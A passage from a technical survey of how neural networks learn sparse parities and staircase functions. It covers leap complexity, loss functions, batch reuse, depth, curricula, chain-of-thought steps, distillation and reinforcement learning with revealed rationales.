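x₁ + x₁x₂…x₅ + x₁x₂…x₉ + x₁x₂…x₁₄

Its monomials bring in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The network had a single hidden layer of 300 neurons with an S-shaped response. Both layers trained together at a constant learning rate, with one new example per step. The error fell in separate drops with plateaus between them:

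| Monomial learned | New bits | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | n = 100 |
| x₁x₂…x₅ | 4 | n³ = 1 million |
| x₁x₂…x₉ | 4 | n³ = 1 million |
| x₁x₂…x₁₄ | 5 | n⁴ = 100 million |

The nine-bit monomial took about as long to learn as the five-bit one, although it is nearly twice as large. The 14-bit monomial, which added five new bits instead of four, took about a hundred times longer. Both results fit the idea that the leap determines the learning time, and neither fits the idea that the monomial's size does. There are about 4 × 10¹⁶ possible 14-bit parities of 100 bits, so the network could hardly have found the last monomial without the earlier ones.

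The evidence for the exact exponents is weaker. All four times come from n = 100, where an extra factor of n looks the same as a constant factor of 100. For example, the two 2022 runs with missing steps had leaps of 2 and 3, for which the conjecture gives n and n² examples, but they took about n² and n²·⁷. Constants and logarithmic factors could explain the difference, but so could a wrong exponent.

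Abbe and colleagues also trained five-layer ResNets on x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂…x₆, which has leap 3, with n = 50, 100, 200 and 400. The plateaus became more pronounced as n grew, until they took up most of the training, which is the direction the conjecture predicts. On x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which has leap 1, a network with one hidden layer and n = 50 had large weights on all three relevant bits in under 5,000 steps, without a plateau.

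In the 100-bit run, the network improves gradually, part by part, because each of the four monomials accounts for a quarter of the initial squared error. But on the approximate figures above, it spends about 98% of the run with three monomials learned and a quarter of the error left. Someone observing only that stretch would see a plateau and then a sudden drop, as with a single parity.

### Staircases with continuous inputs

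Leaps are defined the same way for Gaussian inputs, except that a new input that first appears squared counts as two. This is because a square, like a product of two new inputs, is uncorrelated with any single input.

With such inputs, the leap also depends on the choice of axes. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has leap 1 in the original axes. But if u is (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v is (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the product x₁x₂ equals (u² − v²)/2. Since v appears only as a square, the leap in these axes is 2. If a network's starting weights favour no direction, its training does not depend on the choice of axes, and Abbe and colleagues argue that the largest leap over all axes determines how much training the function requires.

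*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) applies leap complexity to a target that is the sum of two ReLU neurons. The direction halfway between the two has leap 1, and the direction that separates them has leap 2. This difference helps explain why training first finds the shared direction and only later distinguishes the two neurons.

Turnbull and colleagues used their small system of equations to predict when the loss would drop for the targets x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, and compared the predictions with networks of 8,192 neurons. The loss fell in two steps for the first target and three for the second, at roughly the predicted times. In the two-term case, the predicted loss matched well even though individual neurons clearly specialised, which the equations leave out.

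These tests had only two or three inputs, all of them relevant, so the networks didn't have to find which inputs mattered. The results show how long each term takes to learn once the relevant inputs are known, but they don't test how much harder a leap becomes as n grows. Each target had only one run. The inputs also differed greatly in size, with the largest variance about 1,000 times the smallest in one test and about 700 times in the other. Turnbull and colleagues saw clear steps only when the difference was large, so a staircase function does not always produce a staircase-shaped loss curve.

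### When many bits matter

The leap counts the bits a network must find but doesn't measure how hard they are to combine. Abbe and colleagues trained two networks on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with Gaussian inputs and n = 50. Both quickly found the three relevant inputs, but the network with a single hidden layer then had difficulty fitting the monomials, while the five-layer ResNet fitted them sooner.

With many relevant bits, combining them can become the main cost. Abbe and colleagues give an example themselves:

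x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + … + k·xₖ + (a parity of some of these k bits)

Suppose the parity contains the bits with odd coefficients, and the learner knows this rule but not which k of the n input bits are involved. The single-bit terms reveal all the relevant bits, so the parity adds no new ones and the leap is 1. A CSQ learner can read off the coefficients and write down the parity without another query. A regular network trained by SGD still has to build a parity of about k/2 bits. Abbe and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that this may be hard when k is large.

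In a harder version, the rule is unknown. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) adds a parity of n/2 bits to the sum of all n single bits. The leap is again 1, but the single-bit terms are the same whichever half of the bits the parity uses, so they give no information about which half it is. Subtracting them leaves an ordinary parity problem, with about 10²⁹ candidates for n = 100. The lower bound for SQ learners then rules out efficient learning.

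This counterexample does not contradict the conjecture, which holds k fixed while n grows. There are 2ᵏ possible parities of k known bits, and because this number does not depend on n, it counts as a constant factor. The factor is 16 for k = 4 but about 10¹⁵ for k = 50, so the leap predicts how hard a function is to learn only when the function depends on few bits.

Leap complexity can overestimate how hard a function is to learn. The parity of all n bits has leap n, but there is only one such function, so the learner doesn't have to search for the relevant bits. Some networks with initial weights of +1 and −1 can learn it efficiently, although Abbe and colleagues report a conjecture that networks with Gaussian initial weights cannot.

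Ren and colleagues propose a stricter condition for functions of many bits. In a hierarchical staircase function, each monomial must be the product of a small, fixed number of single bits or earlier monomials. The parity of n/2 bits fails this test, because it needs n/2 factors. A function that passes, for n = 8, has three levels of monomials:

- x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

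Each monomial above the bottom level is the product of two monomials from the level below. Decision trees that use each bit at most once also have the staircase property, so the class of functions with this property includes some familiar kinds of program.

Ren and colleagues proved that a deep network can learn hierarchical staircase functions in polynomial time. Each layer forms products of a few features learned so far, and training keeps only the products that correlate with the target. This design builds in much of the search, so the result is weak evidence about what ordinary SGD would do.

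For functions like the eight-bit example, the number of layers grows as the logarithm of n, with 11 layers for 1,024 bits. Ren and colleagues also proved that a fixed number of layers is not enough as n grows. A fixed-depth network of polynomial size, with smooth neurons and limited weights, behaves almost like a polynomial of degree well below √n. In these targets, monomials of √n bits or more account for at least a third of the sum of squared coefficients. Such a network therefore cannot approximate the targets, however it is trained, although their leap is only 2.

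## How the cost of a leap depends on the training method

A leap is the number of new bits a learner must find at once, and how many steps it takes can depend on the training method as well as the target function. The conjecture that a leap of L takes about nᴸ⁻¹ steps assumes that SGD minimises squared error and sees each example only once. For some functions, changing either condition eliminates most of those steps, but neither change helps with a sparse parity.

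### Other losses

Take the sum of all four three-bit monomials on four relevant bits:

x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄

The function's leap is 3, because any monomial learned first introduces three new bits. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) showed in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* that the leap falls to 1 if training minimises absolute error instead of squared error.

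The loss function matters because it determines how the label enters the gradient. With squared error, each gradient entry is the average of (output − label) times some function of the input, so the gradient depends on the label only through its correlations with such functions. Absolute error replaces the difference with its sign, which can correlate with input bits that are uncorrelated with the label.

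The table groups the 16 patterns of the four bits by how many bits are −1:

| Bits equal to −1 | Patterns | Label | Average of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | −1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | −4 | −1 |

The correlation between the label and x₁ is (4 − 4 + 0 − 4 + 4)/16 = 0, while the correlation between the label's sign and x₁ is (1 − 2 + 0 − 2 + 1)/16 = −1/8. By symmetry, the other three relevant bits give the same results, and irrelevant bits give zero. A network that trains on absolute error and whose output starts at 0 therefore gets a signal about every relevant bit from the first step.

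Joshi and colleagues tested this for n = 100, 300 and 500, with random coefficients on the four monomials. They trained a network with one hidden layer on one new example per step. With absolute error, the number of steps grew in proportion to n. With squared error, it grew faster than n, and in the equations for very large n, training never left its starting point. Adding the cube of the absolute error to the squared error also avoided this problem.

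They proved that absolute error always makes the leap as small as it is for an unrestricted SQ learner. Some other losses give a leap between that one and the leap for squared error, and for some functions a different loss gives a larger leap than squared error does.

The loss also affects whether a learner has to proceed in steps. On the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, a CSQ learner needs about n queries if each query can depend on earlier answers, but about n⁴ if it must fix them all in advance. With absolute error, about n queries are enough in both cases, because the label is 4 only when all four bits are +1. If a network's output were 3.5 on every input, the sign of its error would identify exactly those examples and would have correlation −1/8 with each of the four bits. At an output of 0, where training usually starts, the sign reveals only x₁. A learner using absolute error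 therefore does not have to find the bits in order, although ordinary training may still do so.

### Using the same examples twice

Repeating examples can have a similar effect, even with squared error. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, studied networks that take several gradient steps on one batch, whose size is proportional to n. The mechanism needs only two steps:

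1. In the first step, each example adds a multiple of its own input to a neuron's weights, scaled by its label.

2. When the same example comes round again, its label has therefore shifted the neuron's weighted sum. This shift does not vanish for large n, because the product of an input with itself is about n, while its product with another example's input is only about √n in size. The other examples together add noise comparable to the shift.

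3. The second gradient multiplies the label y by the neuron's slope at the shifted sum. Since the slope now depends on y as well, the product contains powers such as y² and y³.

4. Those powers can correlate with inputs that y does not correlate with. For the sum of four monomials above, the average of y³x₁ is (64 − 16 + 0 − 16 + 64)/16 = 6.

Dandi and colleagues call this "hidden progress", but it differs from the kind that Barak and colleagues observed. After the first step, the weights may have no component along the relevant directions. The progress is in how the neuron responds to its training examples, so a researcher who tracked only the relevant weights would miss it.

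The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, though the argument above does not seem to depend on that. If some polynomial of the label correlates with a relevant direction, the network can begin aligning with that direction in two steps. About n further examples are then enough to learn the function. This result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing examples could reduce the number needed no further than about nᴸᐟ².

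In simulations with 5,000 inputs and a batch of 15,000 examples, Dandi and colleagues trained a single ReLU neuron on the target z³ − 3z, where z is the input along one hidden direction. The neuron learned nothing about the direction when it received new examples at every step, but it clearly correlated with the direction after two steps when it reused the same batch. Both methods failed on z⁴ − 6z² + 3. Replacing z with −z leaves this target unchanged, so no function of the label can correlate with z.

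Real data sets often contain near-duplicates, so even a single pass may effectively reuse some examples. Dandi and colleagues therefore consider their theory more realistic than one that assumes every example is new and independent.

### The generative leap

These results created a need for a measure that allows any transformation of the label. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) defines one for Gaussian inputs. Suppose a learner has found some of the hidden directions. Let k be the lowest degree of a polynomial in the remaining directions that correlates with some function of the label and the known directions. The learner adds the directions revealed by this correlation and repeats the process. The generative leap is the largest k across these steps.

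The original leap comes from the same process, except that the label can only appear multiplied by a function of the known directions, so the generative leap is never larger than the original. For the target y = z³ − 3z, the averages of yz and yz² are both 0, so the original leap is 3. But the average of y³z is 324, so the generative leap is 1. Ignoring constants, the original leap suggests about n² examples for one-pass SGD, or 25 million for n = 5,000. The generative leap suggests about n, or 5,000.

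Damian and colleagues proved that the generative leap, written k here, determines how many examples are needed by efficient algorithms based on low-degree polynomials, which are a broad class. These algorithms need about nᵏᐟ² examples, or about n if k is 1 or 2. The algorithm Damian and colleagues found that achieves this number compares pairs of examples instead of following a gradient. There are about nᵏ pairs among nᵏᐟ² examples, so comparing them all reduces the number of examples needed but not the computation.

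Many familiar functions have a generative leap of at most 2, including all polynomials and all ReLU networks that depend on a few directions. The exception is the Gaussian version of a parity, the sign of z₁z₂…zᵣ, whose leap is r by either definition. Its difficulty depends on the hidden directions being exactly perpendicular, and almost any linear change to them reduces the generative leap to 2 or less. However, a slight tilt leaves only a weak signal, so learning could still take many examples in practice.

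A small generative leap also doesn't guarantee easy learning when the target depends on many directions. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) considers sums of polynomials, each of one hidden direction, where the number of directions grows as a small power of n. An SQ learner could easily learn any one of these polynomials alone, but for the sum, the exponent of n in the lower bound can be arbitrarily large, depending on the choice of polynomials.

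### Why a parity gains nothing

Transforming the label helps with the sum of four monomials because its label takes five values. A parity's label y is always +1 or −1, so any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of y. For instance, y² is 1 and y³ is y. Only the correlation with y can therefore reveal which bits matter. With absolute error, for example, the sign of (output − label) is −y whenever the output lies between −1 and 1.

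For parities, SQ learning reduces to CSQ learning. Joshi and colleagues proved that the SQ and CSQ leaps are equal for every target with two possible labels, so a k-sparse parity has leap k whatever the loss. A better loss can still reduce the constant factors.

Labels with only two values also limit what batch reuse can do. Joshi and colleagues observe that two steps on the same batch act roughly like one step on a modified loss, and no modified loss lowers a parity's leap. Paren's Transformers learned parities sooner from repeated examples than from new ones, so that speedup must have another cause.

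### Networks that imitate other algorithms

Parities are easy to learn outside the SQ model, where a learner can use Gaussian elimination. As *On the Power of Learning from k-Wise Queries* (2017) explains, elimination needs queries that examine several examples together. SGD with one example per step can do the equivalent by storing one example in the weights and combining it with the next.

Abbe and Sandon proved a general version of this in *On the universality of deep learning* (2020). If some algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time, then SGD can learn it too, on a network of polynomial size. The network's wiring and starting weights are the same for every target function in the class. They make the network imitate the other algorithm, using SGD's updates as memory. The construction still works with a small amount of noise in the gradients.

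For parities, the imitation network has about n² connections and a number of layers proportional to log n. It needs nearly this many connections. Abbe and Sandon point to an earlier result that a network with far fewer than n²/log n connections, each storing a number of limited precision, cannot learn parities from polynomially many examples. A much smaller network can represent any parity, but learning one quickly takes more memory than storing the answer. Elimination, for instance, keeps up to n equations with n entries each.

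The imitation fails when each gradient averages over a large batch, because the average hides the individual examples. In a batch of 1,000, changing one label typically shifts the average by about a thousandth. In 2021, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that SGD can always simulate an SQ learner, and that whether it can do more depends on how precise the gradients are relative to the batch size.

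SGD can imitate any efficient learner on a suitable network, so no lower bound can hold for all networks trained by SGD. Lower bounds for learning parities therefore require a further condition, such as a regular network or noisy gradients. Joshi and colleagues expect SGD on regular networks to stay within the SQ limits even when it reuses examples, but they have not proved it.

### Starting weights

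Even in a regular network, the starting weights can decide whether a parity is learnable. The clearest case is the parity of all n bits. If every weight of a neuron is +1 or −1, and m of the products wᵢxᵢ are −1, then the neuron's weighted sum is n − 2m. The parity is +1 or −1 depending on whether m is even or odd, up to a sign that the weights fix. For four bits and weights of +1, the possible sums and parities are:

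| Weighted sum | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The neuron's sum already determines the answer, so the network only has to learn a zigzag function of that sum and doesn't have to find the relevant bits.

In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved that networks learn this parity efficiently from such weights. They also added Gaussian noise to the starting weights. Learning still works if the noise has a standard deviation of up to about 1/n, but fails if the standard deviation is a large enough constant. For 100 bits, noise of 0.01 per weight shifts the sum by about 0.1, small compared with the spacing of 2 between neighbouring sums. Noise of 1 per weight shifts it by about 10, which scrambles the pattern. Where learning breaks down between these two scales is an open question.

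Given the failure with large noise, purely Gaussian weights probably fail too. Shoshani and Shamir's theorem supports this for ReLU networks trained on the correlation loss with noisy gradients.

Starting weights matter for sparse functions too. If a network's starting weights favour no direction in the input space, training treats the axes, which correspond to single bits, like any other direction. Joshi and colleagues note that such a method needs at least about n examples to learn a parity, although about log n would be enough to identify it. This also explains why such a network takes n steps to learn a function of leap 1. Starting with most weights at zero and penalising the total size of the weights breaks this symmetry between directions, and can reduce the number of examples to about log n.

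### Depth and the order of learning

A network's depth can matter as much as its starting weights. Ren and colleagues proved in July 2026 that a network whose depth grows as log n can learn the larger versions of the previous section's eight-bit hierarchical staircase, but a constant-depth network cannot, even though these functions have a leap of only 2. They also showed that if the target's average square is 1, a constant-depth network's average squared error is at least 1/16 once n is large enough. The proof covers smooth neurons, including several common types, but not ReLU neurons.

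The deep network succeeds by narrowing the search at every layer. For n = 1,024, the target has 1,023 monomials out of 2¹⁰²⁴ possible ones, but each layer has to search at most about 2.1 million products of the bits and monomials found so far.

If an intermediate product does not itself contribute to the label, the lower layers may need help from the upper ones. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, October 2026) describes how this help can produce a staircase that runs backwards through the network.

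The idea is easiest to see with bits, although their analysis uses Gaussian inputs. Let the target be y = x₁ + x₁x₂x₃. The product x₂x₃ has no correlation with y, so a lower layer trained alone gets no signal to form it. The bit x₁ does correlate with y, and an upper layer can learn to respond to it. The gradient that reaches the lower layer then contains y multiplied by x₁, which equals 1 + x₂x₃, so the lower layer now gets a signal to form x₂x₃.

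The paper also describes how a lower feature and the upper layer's response to it grow together. Near the start of training, each grows at a rate proportional to the other:

da/dt = s·b and db/dt = s·a

Here a is the strength of the lower feature, b is the strength of the response, and s measures how well the two together match the label. If a starts at 0.01 and b at 0, both reach about 0.74 when st = 5. The feature and the response can therefore strengthen each other before either is fully formed.

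The equations hold only for small starting weights and a short time, with the surrounding layers fixed. To test the idea on data, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues built an algorithm that approximates this feedback without running ordinary SGD. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the algorithm was more accurate than a version without the feedback.

### Greedy decision trees

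Decision trees, by contrast, do need each step to improve their predictions. A tree splits the examples by the value of one bit, then splits each group again, and so on. The usual training method is greedy, meaning that it splits each group on the bit that correlates best with the label in that group.

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, proved that this method can learn a function of a few bits from about log n examples if the function has the merged-staircase property, for almost all coefficients. Without the property, the number of examples must grow exponentially with n.

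The two-bit parity x₁x₂ shows why. Once the tree has split on either bit, the other predicts the label perfectly. But until then neither bit correlates with the label, so the early splits are essentially random. Each split halves the examples, so a million examples allow about 20 splits in a row. With n = 1,000 bits, the chance that 20 random splits include either relevant bit is about 4%. Raising that chance to one half would take about 293 splits, and therefore about 10⁸⁸ examples.

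SGD can learn the same function from about n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For larger parities, of k bits, Kou and colleagues showed that sign SGD needs about nᵏ⁻¹ examples, still far fewer than exponentially many. SGD differs from a tree because it changes all its weights together, whereas a tree must split on one bit at a time. Small weights on x₁ and x₂ each produce a gradient on the other, much as the lower feature and the upper response do above.

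The tree also needs many examples when the intermediate term is very small. The function αx₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has the merged-staircase property whenever α is not zero, but Tan and colleagues proved that greedy training needs at least on the order of 1/α² examples, until that number becomes exponential in n. For α = 0.01, the 1/α² bound is about 10,000 examples.

Greedy trees, however, need fewer examples than ordinary SGD on functions of leap 1 with sizeable coefficients: only about log n, compared with about n. A tree splits on single bits from the start, while the network has to find them among all the directions in which its weights could point.

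## Supplying the intermediate steps

A parity of k bits has a leap of k under every loss function, but only when the input bits are independent and uniformly random. Changing the input distribution, or labelling the intermediate results as well as the final answer, can replace that single leap with a series of small ones.

### Inputs in which most bits agree

Suppose each of n bits is independently +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Each bit then has mean μ = 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p = 0.9. Let y = x₁x₂x₃ be the parity of the first three bits.

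1. The average of y is μ³, because the bits are independent.

2. The product y · x₁ equals x₂x₃, so its average is μ².

3. If y and x₁ were unrelated, the average of their product would be the product of their averages, μ³ × μ = μ⁴. The difference, μ² − μ⁴, is their covariance.

4. For an irrelevant bit x₄, the product y · x₄ contains four different bits. Its average is μ⁴, so the covariance is exactly zero.

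With fair coin flips, μ is 0 and so is every covariance. With p = 0.9, the covariance is 0.23 for a relevant bit. The label is +1 on 82% of inputs with x₁ = +1 and on 18% of those with x₁ = −1. A learner can therefore find the three bits one at a time, with n tests. The lower bound on queries does not apply because it requires different parities to be uncorrelated.

For k bits, the same calculation gives a covariance of μᵏ⁻¹ − μᵏ⁺¹, so larger parities need a stronger bias. When k = 20, setting p = 0.75 gives a covariance of about 0.0000014, which is too small to be useful in practice. Raising p to 39/40 gives 0.037, which is detectable from a few thousand examples.

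A network that fits the biased examples may still fail on fair coin flips. With 20 relevant bits and p = 39/40, about 99% of examples have at most two relevant bits equal to −1, whereas fair coin flips usually give around ten. In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) therefore trained networks first on biased inputs and then on fair coin flips. Training material ordered like this is called a curriculum.

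They proved that with such a curriculum, SGD can learn any parity with even k using computation that grows as n³k⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the exponent of n no longer depends on k. In the proof, the first layer identifies the relevant bits from one large biased batch, and the output weights then learn from unbiased inputs. The result requires an unusual covariance-based loss and starting weights chosen to suit the proof. For a more common loss, their bound is about n¹⁹, which improves on nᵏ only for large k.

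The experiments used ordinary ReLU networks and squared error. A network with 100 hidden neurons learned a parity of 20 bits out of 100 in 16,000 epochs when the first stage of the curriculum had p = 39/40. Without a curriculum, the same network was still at chance after 25,000 epochs.

The schedule also determined whether learning looked sudden. With two stages, the error on fair coin flips stayed at 50% throughout the first stage and dropped quickly after the switch, so the experimenters chose how long the plateau lasted. When they moved p continuously towards 1/2, the error fell slowly, without that plateau.

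Whoever supplies this curriculum does not need to know which bits matter, since every bit gets the same bias, but they must be able to get labels for inputs they choose. Selecting suitable examples from existing random data would not work, because the chance that at least 90 of 100 fair coin flips come up +1 is about 1.5 in 10¹⁷.

A curriculum can also lead a network to learn the wrong function. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions that equal one parity when few bits are +1 and a different parity otherwise. A network that starts on inputs with few +1s learns the first parity, which doesn't help it learn the second. They proved that for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, noisy gradient descent fails to learn some function of this kind. They conjecture that changing the bias of the input bits continuously would solve the problem.

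### Writing out the steps

The inputs can stay random if the training data include intermediate results. Take a parity of 10 bits out of 100, and number the relevant bits 1 to 10. Its value is the last term in a chain of products:

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = z₁x₂, z₃ = z₂x₃, …, z₁₀ = z₉x₁₀

If the data include every z, each step after the first is a parity of two values the learner can see, the previous result and one new bit, so the learner has to find only that bit. Multiplying two consecutive results isolates it, as in z₃z₄ = x₄. Finding the bits in order takes at most 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 tests, compared with 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates for the whole parity.

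If a learner does not know that each step uses the previous result, it can test every pair of available values. There are 4,950 pairs for z₂ and 5,778 for z₁₀, with a total of 48,234 over all nine products. There are about 360 million times as many ten-bit parities.

The author of the worked examples supplies these steps and, unlike the designer of a biased curriculum, has to know the relevant bits.

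In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) were the first to prove that intermediate labels can let a neural network learn an otherwise unlearnable problem. They studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, learning parities of half the input bits. When the training data includes the intermediate parities, the numbers of examples and updates needed grow only polynomially with n.

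During training, the network receives the correct earlier results even if its own were wrong, a method called teacher forcing. During testing, it relies on its own results, so errors can carry over to later steps. Wies and colleagues showed that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the separate steps. Nine steps that each fail on 0.1% of inputs therefore give a wrong answer on at most 0.9% of inputs.

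The result extends to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, if the training data include enough of the intermediate steps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn some of these functions from final answers alone. So a network can learn even a complicated algorithm in small pieces if someone who already has the algorithm writes out its steps.

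### How a Transformer uses the steps

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a simplified one-layer Transformer trained with teacher forcing can learn any parity in a single gradient update. They arranged the intermediate steps as a tree, multiplying the relevant bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on.

The network has a built-in function that turns the average of two bits into their product, so it only has to learn which two earlier values each step needs. At first, its attention is spread evenly over all earlier values. The gradient for a step z contains the average of z · a · b for every pair of earlier values a and b. For the correct pair, z = ab, so this average is exactly 1. For other pairs, it is close to zero, with random error of about 1/√N for N examples. With slightly more than n² examples, the correct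 pair can be distinguished from the others, and one large update moves the attention to it. The network can learn all the steps at the same time because the data already contain the correct inputs to each.

If the network has to use its own earlier results during training, it learns the tree one level at a time. Kim and Suzuki proved that log₂ k updates are then enough, which is five for k = 32. This version needs an added filter that blocks a level's output until the level below produces informative results.

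They tested less idealised training on 64 bits, with 100,000 examples and smaller updates. For k = 32, the network trained only on final answers stayed at chance. A network trained on the steps, but without teacher forcing or the filter, reduced its error on the steps but still failed on the final answer. Training succeeded with either aid. With teacher forcing, the average error on the steps fell steadily after a short delay, and the error on the final answer dropped rapidly only when the step error was close to zero. With the filter, the step error fell in stages as the network learned each level.

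The final answer can stay near chance while the intermediate steps improve. Computing a 32-bit parity takes 31 products, and each mistake reverses the sign of the answer. If each product is independently wrong with probability e, the final answer has correlation (1 − 2e)³¹ with the truth.

| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the final answer |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50.05% |
| 95% | 51.9% |
| 99% | 76.7% |
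| 99.9% | 97.0% |

Such a network gets gradually better at the intermediate steps, but its final answers barely improve until each step is more than 95% accurate.

In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) used the chain with one new bit per step. They proved that a simplified Transformer can learn it from about n examples when k is only slightly smaller than n. Without the steps, the number of examples must grow exponentially with k if the network has limited memory and sees each example only a fixed number of times.

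In their experiments with standard Transformers and n = 100, a one-layer network learned parities of k = 20 to 100 bits from written-out steps, and the number of examples it needed grew roughly in proportion to k. Without the steps, it failed to learn a parity of 4 bits within the limit of 10 million examples. After training with the steps, the network attended at each step mostly to the bit being added.

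Training without steps concentrated attention in the same way, but more slowly. On a parity of 6 bits out of 20, most of the Transformers that Wen and colleagues tested reached perfect accuracy when trained on 10,000 examples repeated up to 1,000 times. With written-out steps, five passes were enough. In a run with 50,000 examples and no steps, the loss stayed flat while attention steadily narrowed, and accuracy jumped once all parts of the attention had narrowed. With a million examples, attention stayed diffuse and the network failed, much as Paren's Transformers did on larger data sets. These results link narrow attention with success, but Wen and colleagues did not change the attention directly to test whether it was the cause.

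### When worked examples are rare

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers to compute the parity of all the input bits. A small share s of the examples included the intermediate steps, and the rest gave only the answer. The networks first learned to predict the next symbol, as language models do.

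The models quickly learned to produce correct chains but could not learn to give the answer in one step. When sampled at random, they produced the chain with probability s and otherwise guessed, so their accuracy was s + (1 − s)/2, or 62.5% for s = 1/4.

Accuracy was only 50%, however, when the network always chose the most likely next symbol. A worked solution begins with x₁, and so does half of all guesses. Among responses that begin with x₁, the share that continue as a worked solution is therefore

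s / (s + (1 − s)/2) = 2s/(1 + s)

This exceeds one half only if s is greater than 1/3. Below that, stopping after the first symbol is more likely than continuing, so the network outputs only a guess every time. Tsilivis and colleagues found this threshold in experiments and proved it for a simpler model.

Training then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the network generates answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. If each round keeps only the correct responses and trains on them, it removes half of the guesses and none of the worked solutions, so the ratio of worked solutions to guesses doubles. One round raises the share of worked solutions from s = 1/4 to 40%, which is already above the threshold. From a starting share of 1%, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold.

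With 50 bits and s = 1/4, accuracy stayed at 50% through roughly 10 million examples of next-symbol training. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% using a tiny fraction as many examples, as the typical response grew from 1 symbol to 50. If reinforcement learning began too early, responses could grow longer without becoming correct.

The jump came well after the network had learned the steps. Sampling several responses before the jump would have produced some correct worked solutions, but testing only the most likely response did not reveal the ability.

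### Learning from a half-trained teacher

Another network can also supply the steps. In distillation, a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher, usually a larger network that has finished training. For a parity, a perfect teacher's labels match the true labels, so learning from them doesn't make the relevant bits easier to find.

A half-trained teacher can be more useful because of its mistakes. For example, the opposite of the majority vote of three bits is a partly correct prediction of their parity, and it has correlation −1/2 with each bit. A student that learns from such predictions can find the bits one at a time.

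*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a signal of this kind in real training runs. The teacher had 50,000 hidden neurons and learned a parity of 6 bits out of 100. While its accuracy was rising, between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps, its outputs correlated much more strongly with the six relevant bits than with the others. The correlations faded as training continued.

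The researchers saved copies of the teacher from the beginning, middle and end of the rise. For each copy, they trained a 100-neuron student on that copy's outputs for a million steps, then on the finished teacher's outputs. Only the student trained first on the middle copy, saved at 10.2 million steps, reached 100% accuracy. The teacher's outputs were almost pure yes-or-no labels, so the help came from which inputs it labelled wrongly, not from how confident it was.

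Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) had also used a curriculum to help networks identify the relevant bits of a parity, but Panigrahi and colleagues point out that this curriculum changed the inputs. Distillation changes only the labels, and each input bit is still a fair coin flip.

Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed target error, a student that learns from one intermediate copy of the teacher and from the finished teacher needs a number of examples that grows as 2ᵏn². A student that learns only from a sufficiently accurate finished teacher needs about nᵏ⁻¹. For n = 100 and k = 6, those expressions equal 640,000 and 10 billion. The proof assumes large batches, while the experiments used one example per step.

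These savings apply only to the student, because the teacher must first find the parity without help. In the experiment, producing the useful copy took about 10 million steps. Distillation passes on the result of that search without reducing the computation the search requires.

The fully trained teacher still contains useful intermediate steps in its hidden layers, though not in its final outputs. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (2025) describes a method in which the student learns from these layers before it learns from the whole network. For sparse parities, the number of examples needed is again the product of a factor exponential in k and a polynomial in n whose exponent does not grow with k.

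### Revealing a solution and then withdrawing it

Reinforcement learning struggles with long solutions if it rewards only complete success. A learner that gets each of 16 steps right half the time succeeds once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts on average, and the failures don't show which steps were wrong.

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* by showing the learner the beginning of a correct solution. If the learner sees the first 15 of 16 steps, it has to guess only the last and succeeds about half the time. Once it has learned that step, training hides the 15th as well, and so on back to the beginning. In the idealised case, the first success at each step takes about two attempts, so all 16 steps take about 32 attempts instead of 65,536.

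The AdaBack method adjusts how much of the solution it reveals for each training example separately. If the average reward on an example falls below a set level, it reveals more of that example's solution next time. Otherwise it reveals less.

They tested it on a chain of parities with 16 input bits. At each step, the model writes a bit it chooses freely, followed by the parity of that bit, the next input bit and the previous parity. The parity it writes must be correct at every step. From the same partial solution, the model can try both values of the free bit. The rewards then show that changing the free bit must also change the parity, which leaves a parity of two bits to learn instead of three.

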